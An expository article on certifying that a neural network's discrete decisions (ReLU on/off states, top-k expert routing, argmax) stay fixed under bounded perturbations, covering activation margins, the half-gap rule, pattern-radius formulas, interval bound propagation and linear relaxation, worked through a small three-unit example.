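# Using activation margins to certify that a network's discrete behavior is stable

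## What is a discrete decision inside a network, and what does a certificate say about it?

Neural networks compute with continuous numbers, but many also make discrete decisions, which are choices among finitely many outcomes made by comparing numbers. For example, a unit in a middle layer is on or off, a router runs two specialist sub-networks for a given word and skips the rest, and a language model emits one token from a vocabulary of many thousands. An activation margin is how far one of the compared numbers must move before the choice changes. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no disturbance from a stated set moves the number that far. Robustness researchers use certificates to show, for instance, that a little noise in an image cannot change a classifier's answer. Certificates also matter to interpretability researchers, who describe what a network computes in terms of its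 parts, because a description that relies on a unit being on holds only while the unit stays on.

### Units, patterns and other choices

A layer takes the list of numbers h from the layer before it and computes, for each of its units, a weighted sum plus a constant:

zᵢ = wᵢ₁h₁ + wᵢ₂h₂ + … + bᵢ

Training sets the weights w and the constants b, called biases. The result zᵢ is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a nonlinear function to it, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit is on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern for a given input is the list of which units are on and which are off. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) defines it as an assignment of a sign to every unit, and calls the set of inputs that share a pattern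 an activation region.

A network with three units is enough to show most of what follows. Its input is x = (2, 1), and its pre-activations are

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ = 1
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁) − 2 ReLU(z₂) = 1

All three units are on. Their margins are 3, 1 and 1, the amounts by which their pre-activations would have to fall to reach zero. These margins measure changes in the pre-activations. The distance the input can move before some unit switches is shorter and has to be calculated separately.

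Three units allow eight on/off combinations, but only five occur here. If units 1 and 2 are both on, unit 3 can be on or off. If unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, z₃ equals z₁, so unit 3 must be on. If unit 1 is off, z₃ is zero or negative, so unit 3 must be off. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) analyzes a similar network and finds seven patterns. Its first layer has the same two sums, but its third unit adds their ReLUs and subtracts 1.

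Patterns matter because fixing one reduces the network to a single linear formula. Each ReLU that is on passes its input through, and each one that is off outputs zero. In the example, z₃ = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂ as long as all three units stay on. But the pattern can change without changing the function. Three of the five patterns have unit 3 off, and the network outputs zero in all three.

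ReLU units are the most studied internal decisions but not the only ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router computes one score per expert (a sub-network) from the current hidden state and runs only the k experts with the highest scores, which is called top-k selection. *ReMoE* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the router first turns the scores into probabilities. With k = 1, top-k selection becomes argmax, which picks a classifier's label, and also a language model's next token when the decoder always takes the highest-scoring one. Argmax needs a rule for ties, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) resolves them in favor of the smallest index so that every input has a class. A fourth kind of decision comes from dividing the range of a hidden value into bands and reading each band as a symbol, for example to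 treat a recurrent network as a machine with finitely many states. The margin is then the distance from the value to the nearer edge of its band, so a value of 0.7 in a band from 0.2 to 0.8 has a margin of 0.1.

All of these decisions reduce to inequalities. A ReLU unit compares its pre-activation with zero, and a band compares a value with fixed edges. Top-k selection compares scores with each other, so both sides of the comparison can change, which affects the arithmetic later.

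### What may change

A decision is stable only relative to a perturbation set, the collection of all changes that the certificate covers. This set is usually a ball around the input x. The l-infinity ball of radius ε contains every x′ in which each coordinate differs from that of x by at most ε. The l2 ball contains every x′ whose straight-line distance from x is at most ε. For x = (2, 1) and ε = 0.1, the l-infinity ball is a square with corners such as (2.1, 1.1), and the l2 ball is the disc that fits inside it. The difference is slight in two dimensions, but in n dimensions a corner of the l-infinity ball is √n times as far from the centre as a face is. For an image network that takes 150,528 numbers as input, that factor is about 388, so a certified radius is informative only when its norm is also given.

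A unit is stable with respect to a set of perturbations if it is on for every perturbation in the set or off for every one, and unstable otherwise. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term in this sense for changes to the input.

A certificate can also cover changes made directly to hidden activations. Suppose an experimenter replaces the outputs of the first layer, here 3 and 1, with values up to 0.1 away. Then z₃ can shift by up to 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, and unit 3 stays on. A ball of hidden vectors may include vectors that no input produces, so this kind of certificate can cover changes that no disturbance of the input could cause, which can make it harder to get.

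Weights can change too, through memory faults, deliberate tampering or compression. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that bits can flip in any stored weight or bias and tries to prove that the flips don't change the network's behavior. Wurm explains why weight changes are harder to reason about than input changes. When only the input is uncertain, it is multiplied by known weights, so everything before a ReLU stays linear in the unknowns. An uncertain weight multiplies an activation that may itself depend on other uncertain weights, so unknowns can be multiplied together. Wurm proves that this alone makes verification as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, even for networks with no nonlinearity, for which the previously studied verification problems have efficient algorithms.

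*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) studies when the full set of activation patterns a network can produce, across all inputs, survives small weight changes. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the set survives exactly when every group of r first-layer weight rows is linearly independent, where r is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden units. The example's first layer, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), meets this condition, so each of its four patterns still occurs for some input after a small weight change. This is a weaker guarantee than one that the input (2, 1) keeps its own pattern.

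Finally, computers round at every arithmetic step, but many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic.

### What a certificate asserts

A certificate guarantees that a particular decision does not change under any perturbation of a given input within a specified set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes the general verification task as checking whether f(x′) satisfies a property P for every x′ in a domain Ω(x). For internal decisions, P concerns a pre-activation or a set of selected indices instead of the final output.

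In the small network, the decision "unit 2 is on" is stable throughout the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around x = (2, 1). Every x′ in the ball has x₁ ≥ 1.9 and x₂ ≤ 1.1, so z₂ ≥ 0.8, which is positive. This is a complete certificate, and it covers infinitely many inputs. It does not establish what unit 2 does at (5, 7), or whether unit 2 being on is a good thing.

A method is sound if it never certifies a decision that can flip. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every decision that cannot flip. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound and one that always answers "certified" is complete. Most fast methods are sound but incomplete. They compute a range that contains every value the network can produce, and possibly others. If the whole range is on the right side of the threshold, the decision cannot flip. If the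 range crosses the threshold, the method cannot certify the decision, even though it may be stable.

Verification researchers consider a wrong answer much worse than no answer, and the scoring of the field's annual competition reflects this. In the 2026 round, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer carried a 150-point penalty (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

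Running the network on many members of the perturbation set takes less computation than proving that a decision is stable, and a single failing sample shows that it isn't. Passing samples prove stability only if the set is finite and every member is tested. One reason is that the failures can occupy too little of the set's volume for random sampling to find them. Suppose they fill a small cube whose side is a hundredth of the side of the perturbation cube, in ten dimensions. They make up 10⁻²⁰ of the set, and a billion random samples have about one chance in a hundred billion of hitting them.

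Attacks that search with gradients instead of sampling blindly can also miss counterexamples. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks, with inputs of at most 75 numbers, to misclassify particular planted points and classify correctly everywhere else in the allowed range. They then attacked the networks with a gradient search of 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. They kept the 206 planted errors that neither method found. In the two networks they examined more closely, the errors lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly, inside perturbation sets hundreds of times wider. These networks were built to hide their errors, so they give no estimate of how often attacks miss errors in ordinary networks. But they show that a strong attack can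 find no counterexample even when one exists. Xiao and colleagues point out that, for a whole test set, attacks give an upper bound on the share of inputs that are robust and certificates give a lower bound.

Even when a verification method is proven sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. Zhou and colleagues built their networks to test verifiers, and two leading tools certified all nine false properties of one network. The tools shared a library that treated every pooling layer as moving by exactly its own width at each step, an error the developers have since fixed. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted the answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample: 955 from one early prototype, 94 from an established tool, and one from the winner.

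### The half-gap rule

Top-k selection has a simple certificate that requires only the scores and a bound on how far they can move. The score gap, g, is the lowest selected score minus the highest unselected score. If g is positive and every score moves by less than g/2, the selected set does not change.

To prove this, let m be the midpoint between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. Selected scores start at m + g/2 or higher, and unselected scores start at m − g/2 or lower. If each score changes by less than g/2, the selected scores stay above m and the unselected ones stay below it, so the same k scores remain the top k.

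When the top k = 2 of the scores 5.0, 4.2 and 4.0 are selected, the gap between the second and third scores is 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2. The selection stays the same if every score shifts by less than 0.1, which is half the gap because both scores can move toward each other. A shift of 0.11 can change the selection by lowering 4.2 to 4.09 and raising 4.0 to 4.11. With k = 1, the gap is 0.8 and the selection tolerates shifts under 0.4. A ReLU unit's threshold stays at zero, so the unit tolerates any shift smaller than its whole margin.

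Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, trace this rule to work from the 1950s on preferences between items whose values are known only to within a fixed interval. They show that if all we know is that each score moves by at most ε, the top k is guaranteed to stay the same if and only if the gap is at least 2ε. No argument that uses only this bound can therefore certify stability at a smaller gap. When the gap is exactly 2ε, the worst case is a tie, which their definition of a ranking excludes. The strict inequality above makes a tie rule unnecessary.

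The selection can change only if some unselected j gains on some selected i by at least i's original lead, so a bound on the differences between shifts can certify selections that a bound on each shift separately cannot. In the example, if every score rises by 3, the selection stays the same, but the half-gap rule gives no guarantee.

The gap and the bound must also be in the same units. Zhu and colleagues prove the rule for routing probabilities, not raw scores. The usual softmax function converts scores of 5.0, 4.2 and 4.0 to probabilities of about 0.550, 0.247 and 0.202. The ranking is the same, but the gap between the second and third is now about 0.045, which should not be compared with a bound on the raw scores.

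When the shifts are too large for the rule, the selection may change. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) proves that if each score is off by at most η, the set chosen from the disturbed scores loses at most 2η in total true score for every item swapped out. Swapping 4.2 for 4.0 loses 0.2, which is tolerable if the scores measure quality. The bound doesn't help someone whose explanation of the network depends on which expert ran.

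Measured gaps vary a great deal between tasks. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues rounded the weights of image and text models to 4 bits and compared the top-ranked answers before and after. The top answer changed for about 3 to 6% of inputs when they used fine-tuned models as classifiers, and for 33 to 46% of queries when they used the same model families to retrieve images or documents. They attribute the difference to training, which pushes the correct class away from every other class but separates a document only from the few it was paired with. Even for classifiers that kept their accuracy, the exact top five stayed the same for only 28 to 47% of inputs, and the researchers judged the gaps below first place too small for the top-k rule to be usable in their setting.

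A wide gap is not evidence that the selection is right. *PAGR* (2026), which proves the same rule for document retrieval, adds that a systematically biased encoder is perfectly stable.

The rule also does not supply the bound on the shifts. Zhou and colleagues measured the shifts by running the original and rounded models on the same input and subtracting, which covers only that input and one altered set of weights. For use after deployment, they instead calibrate a threshold on sample inputs. This caps the probability of accepting a changed answer if new inputs come from the same distribution as the samples, so it is a statistical guarantee rather than a certificate. A certificate over a ball of inputs needs an upper bound on the shift that holds at every point in the ball.

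## How far can an input move before some unit switches?

Anyone who has a ReLU network's weights can calculate exactly how far a given input is from the nearest change in its activation pattern. Within this distance, called the pattern radius, every unit keeps its state. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) derives a formula for the l2 radius. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018), from about the same time, derives one for a family of norms that includes l2 and l-infinity. The calculation needs no separate bound on how far each pre-activation can shift, because within the radius every shift follows from a known linear formula.

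### Every unit is linear until the first switch

We want to know which other inputs x′ have the same pattern as a given input x. The pre-activation of a first-layer unit is linear in the input, so the unit has the same state for every x′ on the same side of a flat boundary as x. This boundary is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more.

If x′ agrees with x on the whole first layer, the ReLU outputs that reach a second-layer unit are linear in x′, though they are not linear in general. The unit's pre-activation is then linear in x′ too, so requiring the unit to keep its state adds one more linear inequality. Lee and colleagues repeat this step for every layer and get one inequality per unit. An input has the same pattern as x exactly when it satisfies all these inequalities, so the inputs that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron.

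In the three-unit network, the pattern at (2, 1) has every unit on, which requires

- x₁ + x₂ > 0
- x₁ − x₂ > 0
- −x₁ + 3x₂ > 0

The last two inequalities describe a wedge between the lines x₂ = x₁/3 and x₂ = x₁. The first inequality is redundant because every point in the wedge satisfies it.

A deep unit needs no approximation, even though its formula can be wrong at some inputs. For example, unit 3's formula, −x₁ + 3x₂, gives 5 at (1, 2), but z₃ is 3 there because unit 2 is off. A straight path from (2, 1) to any point where a formula fails must first cross a boundary where some unit switches, and all the formulas are exact up to that crossing. The radius depends only on the first crossing, so errors beyond it don't affect the radius.

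*Deep ReLU Programming* applies the same reasoning to movement in one chosen direction. It solves one linear equation per unit to find the step at which that unit would switch, then takes the smallest of these steps. *AffineLens* (2026) uses the layer-by-layer formulas to list a network's regions, dividing each piece of the input space along the next layer's boundaries.

### The formula

Let gᵢ be the gradient of zᵢ with respect to the input, which is just the list of coefficients in unit i's linear formula. Moving the input by δ changes zᵢ by gᵢ·δ, so reaching the boundary requires |gᵢ·δ| = |zᵢ|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |gᵢ·δ| is at most ‖gᵢ‖₂‖δ‖₂. The move must therefore have length at least |zᵢ|/‖gᵢ‖₂, and a move straight along the gradient achieves this. A ball around x stays inside the polyhedron as long as it reaches none of the boundaries, so the radius is the smallest of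 these distances:

r₂(x) = minᵢ |zᵢ| / ‖gᵢ‖₂

A unit whose gradient is zero can't switch within the region, so its distance counts as infinite.

To measure the input's movement in another norm, Croce and colleagues replace ‖gᵢ‖₂ with the dual norm of gᵢ. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because an l-infinity ball lets every coordinate move by ε at once, and each move can push the pre-activation in the same direction. The dual of l1 is l-infinity, the largest absolute coefficient. The proof is the same, with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz.

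At x = (2, 1) the calculation gives:

| Unit | Pre-activation | Gradient | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (1, 1) | 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | (1, −1) | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The pattern radius is 0.32 in l2 and 0.25 in l-infinity. Units 2 and 3 have the same margin, but unit 3 has the longer gradient, so it switches at less than half the l2 distance. The nearest point where unit 3 switches is (2.1, 0.7) in l2 and (2.25, 0.75) in l-infinity. Both points make z₃ exactly zero, so neither radius could be larger. Interval bounds certify a smaller l-infinity radius here because they don't account for units 1 and 2 depending on the same input.

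For l1, Lee and colleagues relied on the region's convexity, which means that it contains a whole ball if it contains all the ball's corners. A computer can check the 1,568 corners of an l1 ball around a 784-pixel image, but not the 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) corners of an l-infinity ball. They did not use dual norms, which make checking corners unnecessary for both kinds of ball.

The formula also covers comparisons between two scores. The distance at which score j reaches score i is their difference divided by the norm of the difference of their gradients. Lee and colleagues outline this for max-pooling, where a unit outputs the largest of N inputs and so adds N − 1 inequalities. Croce and colleagues use it for the class label. This formula is sharper than the half-gap rule because it accounts for scores that rise and fall together, but it holds only while the units that feed the scores don't switch.

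### What the radius leaves out

Only the smallest distance in such a table guarantees that no unit switches within it. At (1, 2), unit 2 is off and its distance is 0.71, which is the pattern radius. Unit 3's formula there is x₁ + x₂, which gives a distance of 2.12. But unit 3 switches at (1.5, 0.5), only 1.58 away, because unit 2 turns on along the way and changes unit 3's formula. The complete boundary of a deep unit bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. In the example network of *Deep ReLU Programming*, this boundary is a line with two kinks.

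*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) points out that several activation regions can share one linear function, so the radius can also be much smaller than the distance an input can move before the function changes. At (1, −0.9), for example, unit 1 has a pre-activation of 0.1 and the pattern radius is 0.07. But unit 3 is off at this input and stays off for every move shorter than 1.17, so the network's output remains zero over a distance more than sixteen times the pattern radius.

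### Radii in trained networks

Lee and colleagues measured the radius in networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The networks had four hidden layers of 300 units, and pixel values ran from 0 to 1. For an ordinary network, the median l2 radius over the 10,000 test images was 0.0006. Changing one pixel by a single grey level (1/255) moves the image by 0.0039, so for the typical test image, the certified ball contained no other image that an 8-bit file can store. No two test images shared a linear region.

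They then trained networks to have larger radii. Maximizing the formula directly is awkward, because the minimum involves only one unit at a time and the division makes the objective very steep when a gradient is small. Their alternative depends on a property of ReLU units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. It multiplies both the margin and the gradient by 10, so the distance is unchanged too. Training can therefore require every margin to be at least 1 and concentrate on shrinking the gradients. Each unit contributes this penalty to the training loss:

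‖gᵢ‖₂² + C · max(0, 1 − |zᵢ|)

The second term is zero once the margin reaches 1, and C sets how strongly training enforces that target. The method resembles a support vector machine, which places a boundary as far as possible from the training points, but this method moves the boundary of every hidden unit away from them and needs no labels.

With this regularizer, the median radius rose to 0.0092 while accuracy stayed at 98%. This median is slightly larger than the ordinary network's largest radius on any test image, 0.0091. A stronger setting gave a median of 0.0297 at 97% accuracy. The two medians are about 15 and 50 times the ordinary network's median, but the balls are still small. A radius of 0.0297 allows at most 57 of the 784 pixels to change by one grey level. The stronger setting also put some images of different digits that look alike, such as 1 and 7, in the same linear region.

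Recurrent networks apply their units at every time step, and each application adds an inequality. In a speaker-identification network with 512 hidden units, the regularizer raised the median l2 radius from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at equal accuracy. Lee and colleagues tuned that network on its test set, so the comparison is less reliable than the one on MNIST.

### The cost of the gradients

One pass through the network gives every pre-activation, but the formula also needs every unit's gradient. Backpropagation would have to run once per unit to compute these, or 1,200 times for the MNIST network. Lee and colleagues instead freeze the activation pattern, which makes the network linear. They then run the frozen network on the zero vector and on D other vectors, where D is the number of input coordinates. The k-th of these vectors has a 1 in coordinate k and 0 everywhere else, so subtracting the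 zero vector's results from its results gives every unit's derivative with respect to coordinate k. The D + 1 runs are independent, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel.

A training step took 1.3 milliseconds without the regularizer, 312 with the regularizer computed by backpropagation, and 27 with it computed using the frozen network. A random sample of three coordinates gives an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient norms and cut the time to 3 milliseconds, with similar accuracy and radii. This shortcut works only for training, because a certificate needs the exact norms.

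Lee and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network on color photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, which have about 268,000 input values. Computing the radii for images this large required too much computation, so for each of 1,024 test images they used a genetic algorithm to search for nearby images at which the gradient of the correct class's score was as different as possible. Ordinary gradient search doesn't work for this, because the gradient of a piecewise linear function is constant within each region. With the regularizer, the median of the largest change found was about 6% lower, but a search of this kind can't certify that the gradient is stable.

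Croce and colleagues wanted to know how far an image can move before its label changes. The classifier is linear within a region, so the distance to the label boundary is as easy to calculate as the distance to the region's edge, the pattern radius. If the label boundary is nearer, its distance is exactly the smallest change that alters the label. Otherwise the pattern radius is a lower bound on that change. Their regularizer penalizes each distance when it falls below a chosen threshold. With this regularizer, a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units gave the exact smallest change for 99.97% of test images of German traffic signs, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training. But the same kind of network gave exact results for only 0.20% of MNIST images, and convolutional networks for at most 0.09% of images on any of three datasets.

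When the region's edge is nearer than the label boundary, the search can continue in the next region. Croce and colleagues flip the state of the unit whose boundary they cross, recompute the inequalities, and look for a label boundary there. Checking up to five neighboring regions raised their average l2 guarantee for one MNIST network from 0.22 to 0.29. A linear-relaxation method gave 0.69 for the same network because it lets units switch as long as the label stays the same.

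### Recent measurements

The pattern radius is a minimum over all units, so adding a unit can only lower it or leave it the same. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) gives an example from GeoCLIP, a model that converts positions on the Earth into lists of numbers. It compared the states of the model's 9,216 ReLU units at each of 2,340 sites with their states at 32 points on a circle around the site. At every site, at least one unit differed, whether the circle's radius was 1 kilometer or 0.3 kilometers, so the pattern radius at each site is at most 0.3 kilometers.

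Other researchers measure distance from a layer's own input vector, h. The distance from h to a unit's boundary is |w·h + b|/‖w‖₂, and computing it requires no gradients through earlier layers. For unit 3, h is (3, 1) and the distance is 1/√5, or about 0.45. This is a distance between hidden vectors, so it can't replace the input radius of 0.32.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, use this distance to study massive activations, a handful of hidden values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Suppose the k-th coordinate of h is so large that all the others together have a norm below η|hₖ|, for some η less than 1. The large coordinate then contributes |wₖ||hₖ| to a unit's pre-activation, and the others can cancel at most η‖w₋ₖ‖|hₖ| of it, where w₋ₖ stands for the unit's other weights. If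 |wₖ| exceeds η‖w₋ₖ‖ for every unit, a large enough hₖ keeps h more than any chosen distance δ from every boundary in the layer. The required size is

|hₖ| > maxᵢ (δ‖wᵢ‖ + |bᵢ|) / (|wᵢₖ| − η‖wᵢ,₋ₖ‖)

The condition on the weights is hard to meet in a wide layer. For a unit with weights of equal magnitude on 768 coordinates, η must be below about 1/28.

Fahradyan and colleagues extend the result to a ball of inputs passing through a network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. They allow the ball to grow by a factor of 1 + α per layer, where α is the largest norm of any weight matrix. With α = 1, the twelfth layer must tolerate a ball 2,048 times as wide as the original. The proof also leaves out attention and normalization, so it doesn't apply to transformers, the networks behind most language models.

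Their evidence for transformers is experimental. They count the units that take different signs at the corners of a small neighborhood of an input. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations raised this count from 11.7 to 43.1, while zeroing four random activations left it at 11.6. In the larger Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest raised it from 2,483 to 3,256. Large activations seem to keep inputs away from boundaries, but the activation pattern was far from fixed even in the intact Pythia model, where thousands of units switched within the neighborhood.

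### When the weights change

The exact formula also applies to weight changes if only one layer changes. With the input and the pattern fixed, every pre-activation is linear in that layer's weights. In the example, changing unit 2's weights by Δ changes z₂ by Δ·x, so unit 2 can't switch unless Δ has length at least 1/√5, about 0.45. Unit 3 depends on both first-layer rows, since z₃ = (w₁ − 2w₂)·x, and it can switch when their combined change has length 0.2. This is the smallest of the three distances, so it is the pattern radius for changes to the first layer's weights.

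If two layers change together, their unknowns multiply each other, as in Wurm's analysis, and the boundaries become curved. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) likewise gives an exact answer only for one layer when calculating how much the weights must change to alter a predicted label. For several layers, it gives a lower bound based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights do. Weight changes below this bound cannot alter the label, but they can switch hidden units.

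A weaker result holds when all the weights change at once. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) proves that, outside a set of weights with zero volume, an input keeps its pattern under every sufficiently small weight change. Pre-activations vary continuously with the weights, so if none is zero, a small enough change leaves all their signs the same. The theorem gives no bound on how small the change must be.

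Finkel and colleagues, who study the whole set of patterns instead of the pattern at one input, call a setting of the weights pattern-stable if every sufficiently close setting produces the same set. They prove that either of two features of the first layer rules this out:

- One unit has only zero weights. It is off for every input, and an arbitrarily small change turns it on for half of them.
- Two units have opposite weights, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the network has at least two inputs. The units are never on together, but changing the second to (−1, ε) makes both of them on for some inputs.

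Deeper layers can fail even when no unit has all-zero weights. Finkel and colleagues construct such a network, in which a third-layer unit subtracts two identical signals and so always receives zero. Raising one weight from 1 to 1 + ε turns this unit on wherever the signal is positive, and a pattern that used to occur disappears.

Such failures are rare. Finkel and colleagues prove that at every depth, the set of weights that are not pattern-stable has zero volume. Whether a given pattern occurs depends on the signs of finitely many polynomials in the weights, and a small enough change to the weights preserves those signs unless one of the polynomials is exactly zero. But a pattern-stable network can be very close to an unstable one. For example, a first layer with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0.000001) is pattern-stable and produces all four on/off combinations. Rounding 0.000001 to zero leaves only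 two combinations, both units on and both units off.

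## How do bounds on activations prove that a unit cannot switch?

The pattern radius ends at the first switch of any unit, even one that does not affect the decision of interest. A verifier is a program that searches for proofs of stability, and it can try to certify a single unit over a larger set of inputs where other units may switch. To do this, it calculates a lower and an upper bound on the unit's pre-activation over that set. The unit is stable if the lower bound is positive (always on) or the upper bound is at most zero (always off). Tighter bounds settle more cases but take more computation.

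### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) used to train robust classifiers. IBP encloses the possible values of each layer in a box. The box has a center c and a radius r, each a list with one number per unit, and contains every h in which each hⱼ is within rⱼ of cⱼ. For an l-infinity ball around x, the first box has center x and radius ε in every coordinate. Each layer, with weights W and biases b, then takes four steps:

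1. The center of the pre-activations is Wc + b.
2. Their radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. The center minus the radius gives a lower bound l for each pre-activation, and the center plus the radius gives an upper bound u.
4. Applying the ReLU to l and u gives the two ends of the unit's output. Their midpoint and half the distance between them are the c and r for the next layer.

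The radius calculation uses the weights' absolute values because a negative weight flips an interval without making it narrower. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the same calculation using the intervals' endpoints. Their lower bound multiplies positive weights by the lower endpoints and negative weights by the upper endpoints.

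Induction over the layers shows that IBP is sound. The first box contains every allowed input by construction. Now suppose the box entering some layer contains every vector h that an allowed input can produce there. Then

|zᵢ − (Wc + b)ᵢ| = |Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(hⱼ − cⱼ)| ≤ Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| rⱼ = (|W|r)ᵢ

so every pre-activation lies between its bounds. The ReLU never decreases, so l ≤ z ≤ u implies ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u), and the box entering the next layer also contains every possible vector. The argument works for any activation function that never decreases, such as tanh.

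In the three-unit network at x = (2, 1), units 1 and 2 each have two weights of size 1, so their intervals have radius 2ε and are 3 ± 2ε and 1 ± 2ε. Both units stay on for ε below 0.5, and the ReLU then leaves the intervals unchanged. Unit 3 has weights 1 and −2, so its interval has center 3 − 2 = 1 and radius 2ε + 4ε = 6ε. The lower bound 1 − 6ε is positive for ε below 1/6 (about 0.167), but unit 3 actually stays on for ε below 0.25. At ε = 0.2, IBP gives the interval [−0.2, 2.2] and can't certify that unit 3 stays on, although z₃ never falls below 0.2 in that ball.

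The bound of −0.2 combines z₁ = 2.6 with z₂ = 1.4, but no single input produces both values. The first occurs only at the input (1.8, 0.8) and the second only at (2.2, 0.8). The intervals don't record which inputs produce their endpoints, so IBP treats z₁ and z₂ as if they could vary independently. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate the problem with the same two sums and inputs between −1 and 1. Adding the sums gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but IBP gives −4 to 4.

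*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that the bounds are exact in the first layer because the input coordinates vary independently. The bounds become loose in the second layer and usually get looser with depth.

The tightness of interval bounds also depends on how a network computes its function. Throughout the ball of radius 0.2, z₃ equals −x₁ + 3x₂, and a unit that computed this formula directly from the inputs would get the exact interval, [0.2, 1.8]. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for networks that compute with floating-point numbers, the finite-precision numbers that computers use. For any target function, rounded to such numbers, some network matches the rounded function exactly and has exact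 interval bounds on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. The theorem does not imply that ordinary training finds such a network.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation expresses each bound as a linear formula in the inputs and substitutes numbers only at the end. In the example, units 1 and 2 are on for ε below 0.5, so back-substitution replaces z₁ and z₂ with their own formulas. The x₁ terms partly cancel, giving z₃ = −x₁ + 3x₂, as before. Within the ball, z₃ is smallest where x₁ is highest and x₂ is lowest, and its value there is 1 − 4ε. This is positive for every ε below 0.25, which is the true limit.

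The result is exact here because the units that feed unit 3 are stable. An unstable unit needs an approximation, since no single linear formula equals the ReLU on both sides of zero. If the pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope λ from 0 to 1. If the unit's output has a positive coefficient in a later formula, the formula's lower bound uses the lower line and its upper bound uses the upper line, and if the coefficient is negative, each bound uses the other line.

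*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces Fast-Lin, which makes the two lines parallel by setting λ = u/(u − l). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduces CROWN, which chooses the lines separately for each unit and includes Fast-Lin as a special case.

The choice of slope can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take the ball of radius 0.2 around (1, 0.9), where z₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.3 and z₂ between −0.3 and 0.5, so that unit 2 is unstable. The lower bound on z₃ uses the upper line and comes out at 0.9, so unit 3 is on throughout the ball. The upper bound on z₃ uses the lower line and depends on its slope:

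| Slope λ | Upper bound on z₃ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.625 (Fast-Lin) | 2.275 |
| 1 | 2.5 |

Suppose a fourth unit computes 2.25 − ReLU(z₃), so it is on while z₃ is below 2.25. The true maximum of z₃ is 2.2, so the unit is stable, but of these four slopes only 0.5 proves it. A common rule picks the slope that leaves the least area between the two lines, which is 1 when u exceeds −l and 0 otherwise. This fits the lines closely at one unit but can still give a loose bound on later units. Here the rule picks 1, and the resulting bound of 2.5 is looser than the 2.3 that IBP gives.

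Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a refinement, α-CROWN, that adjusts every unit's slope by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the proof is valid whenever the search stops.

In trained networks, back-substitution can tighten bounds a great deal. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced it with IBP in some of the middle layers of a six-layer digit classifier, an output bound loosened by 792. Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with an exact verifier, Reluplex, on small networks. Fast-Lin could guarantee the label only within a third to a half of the true maximum radius, but it was more than 10,000 times faster. It handled networks with more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on a single processor core.

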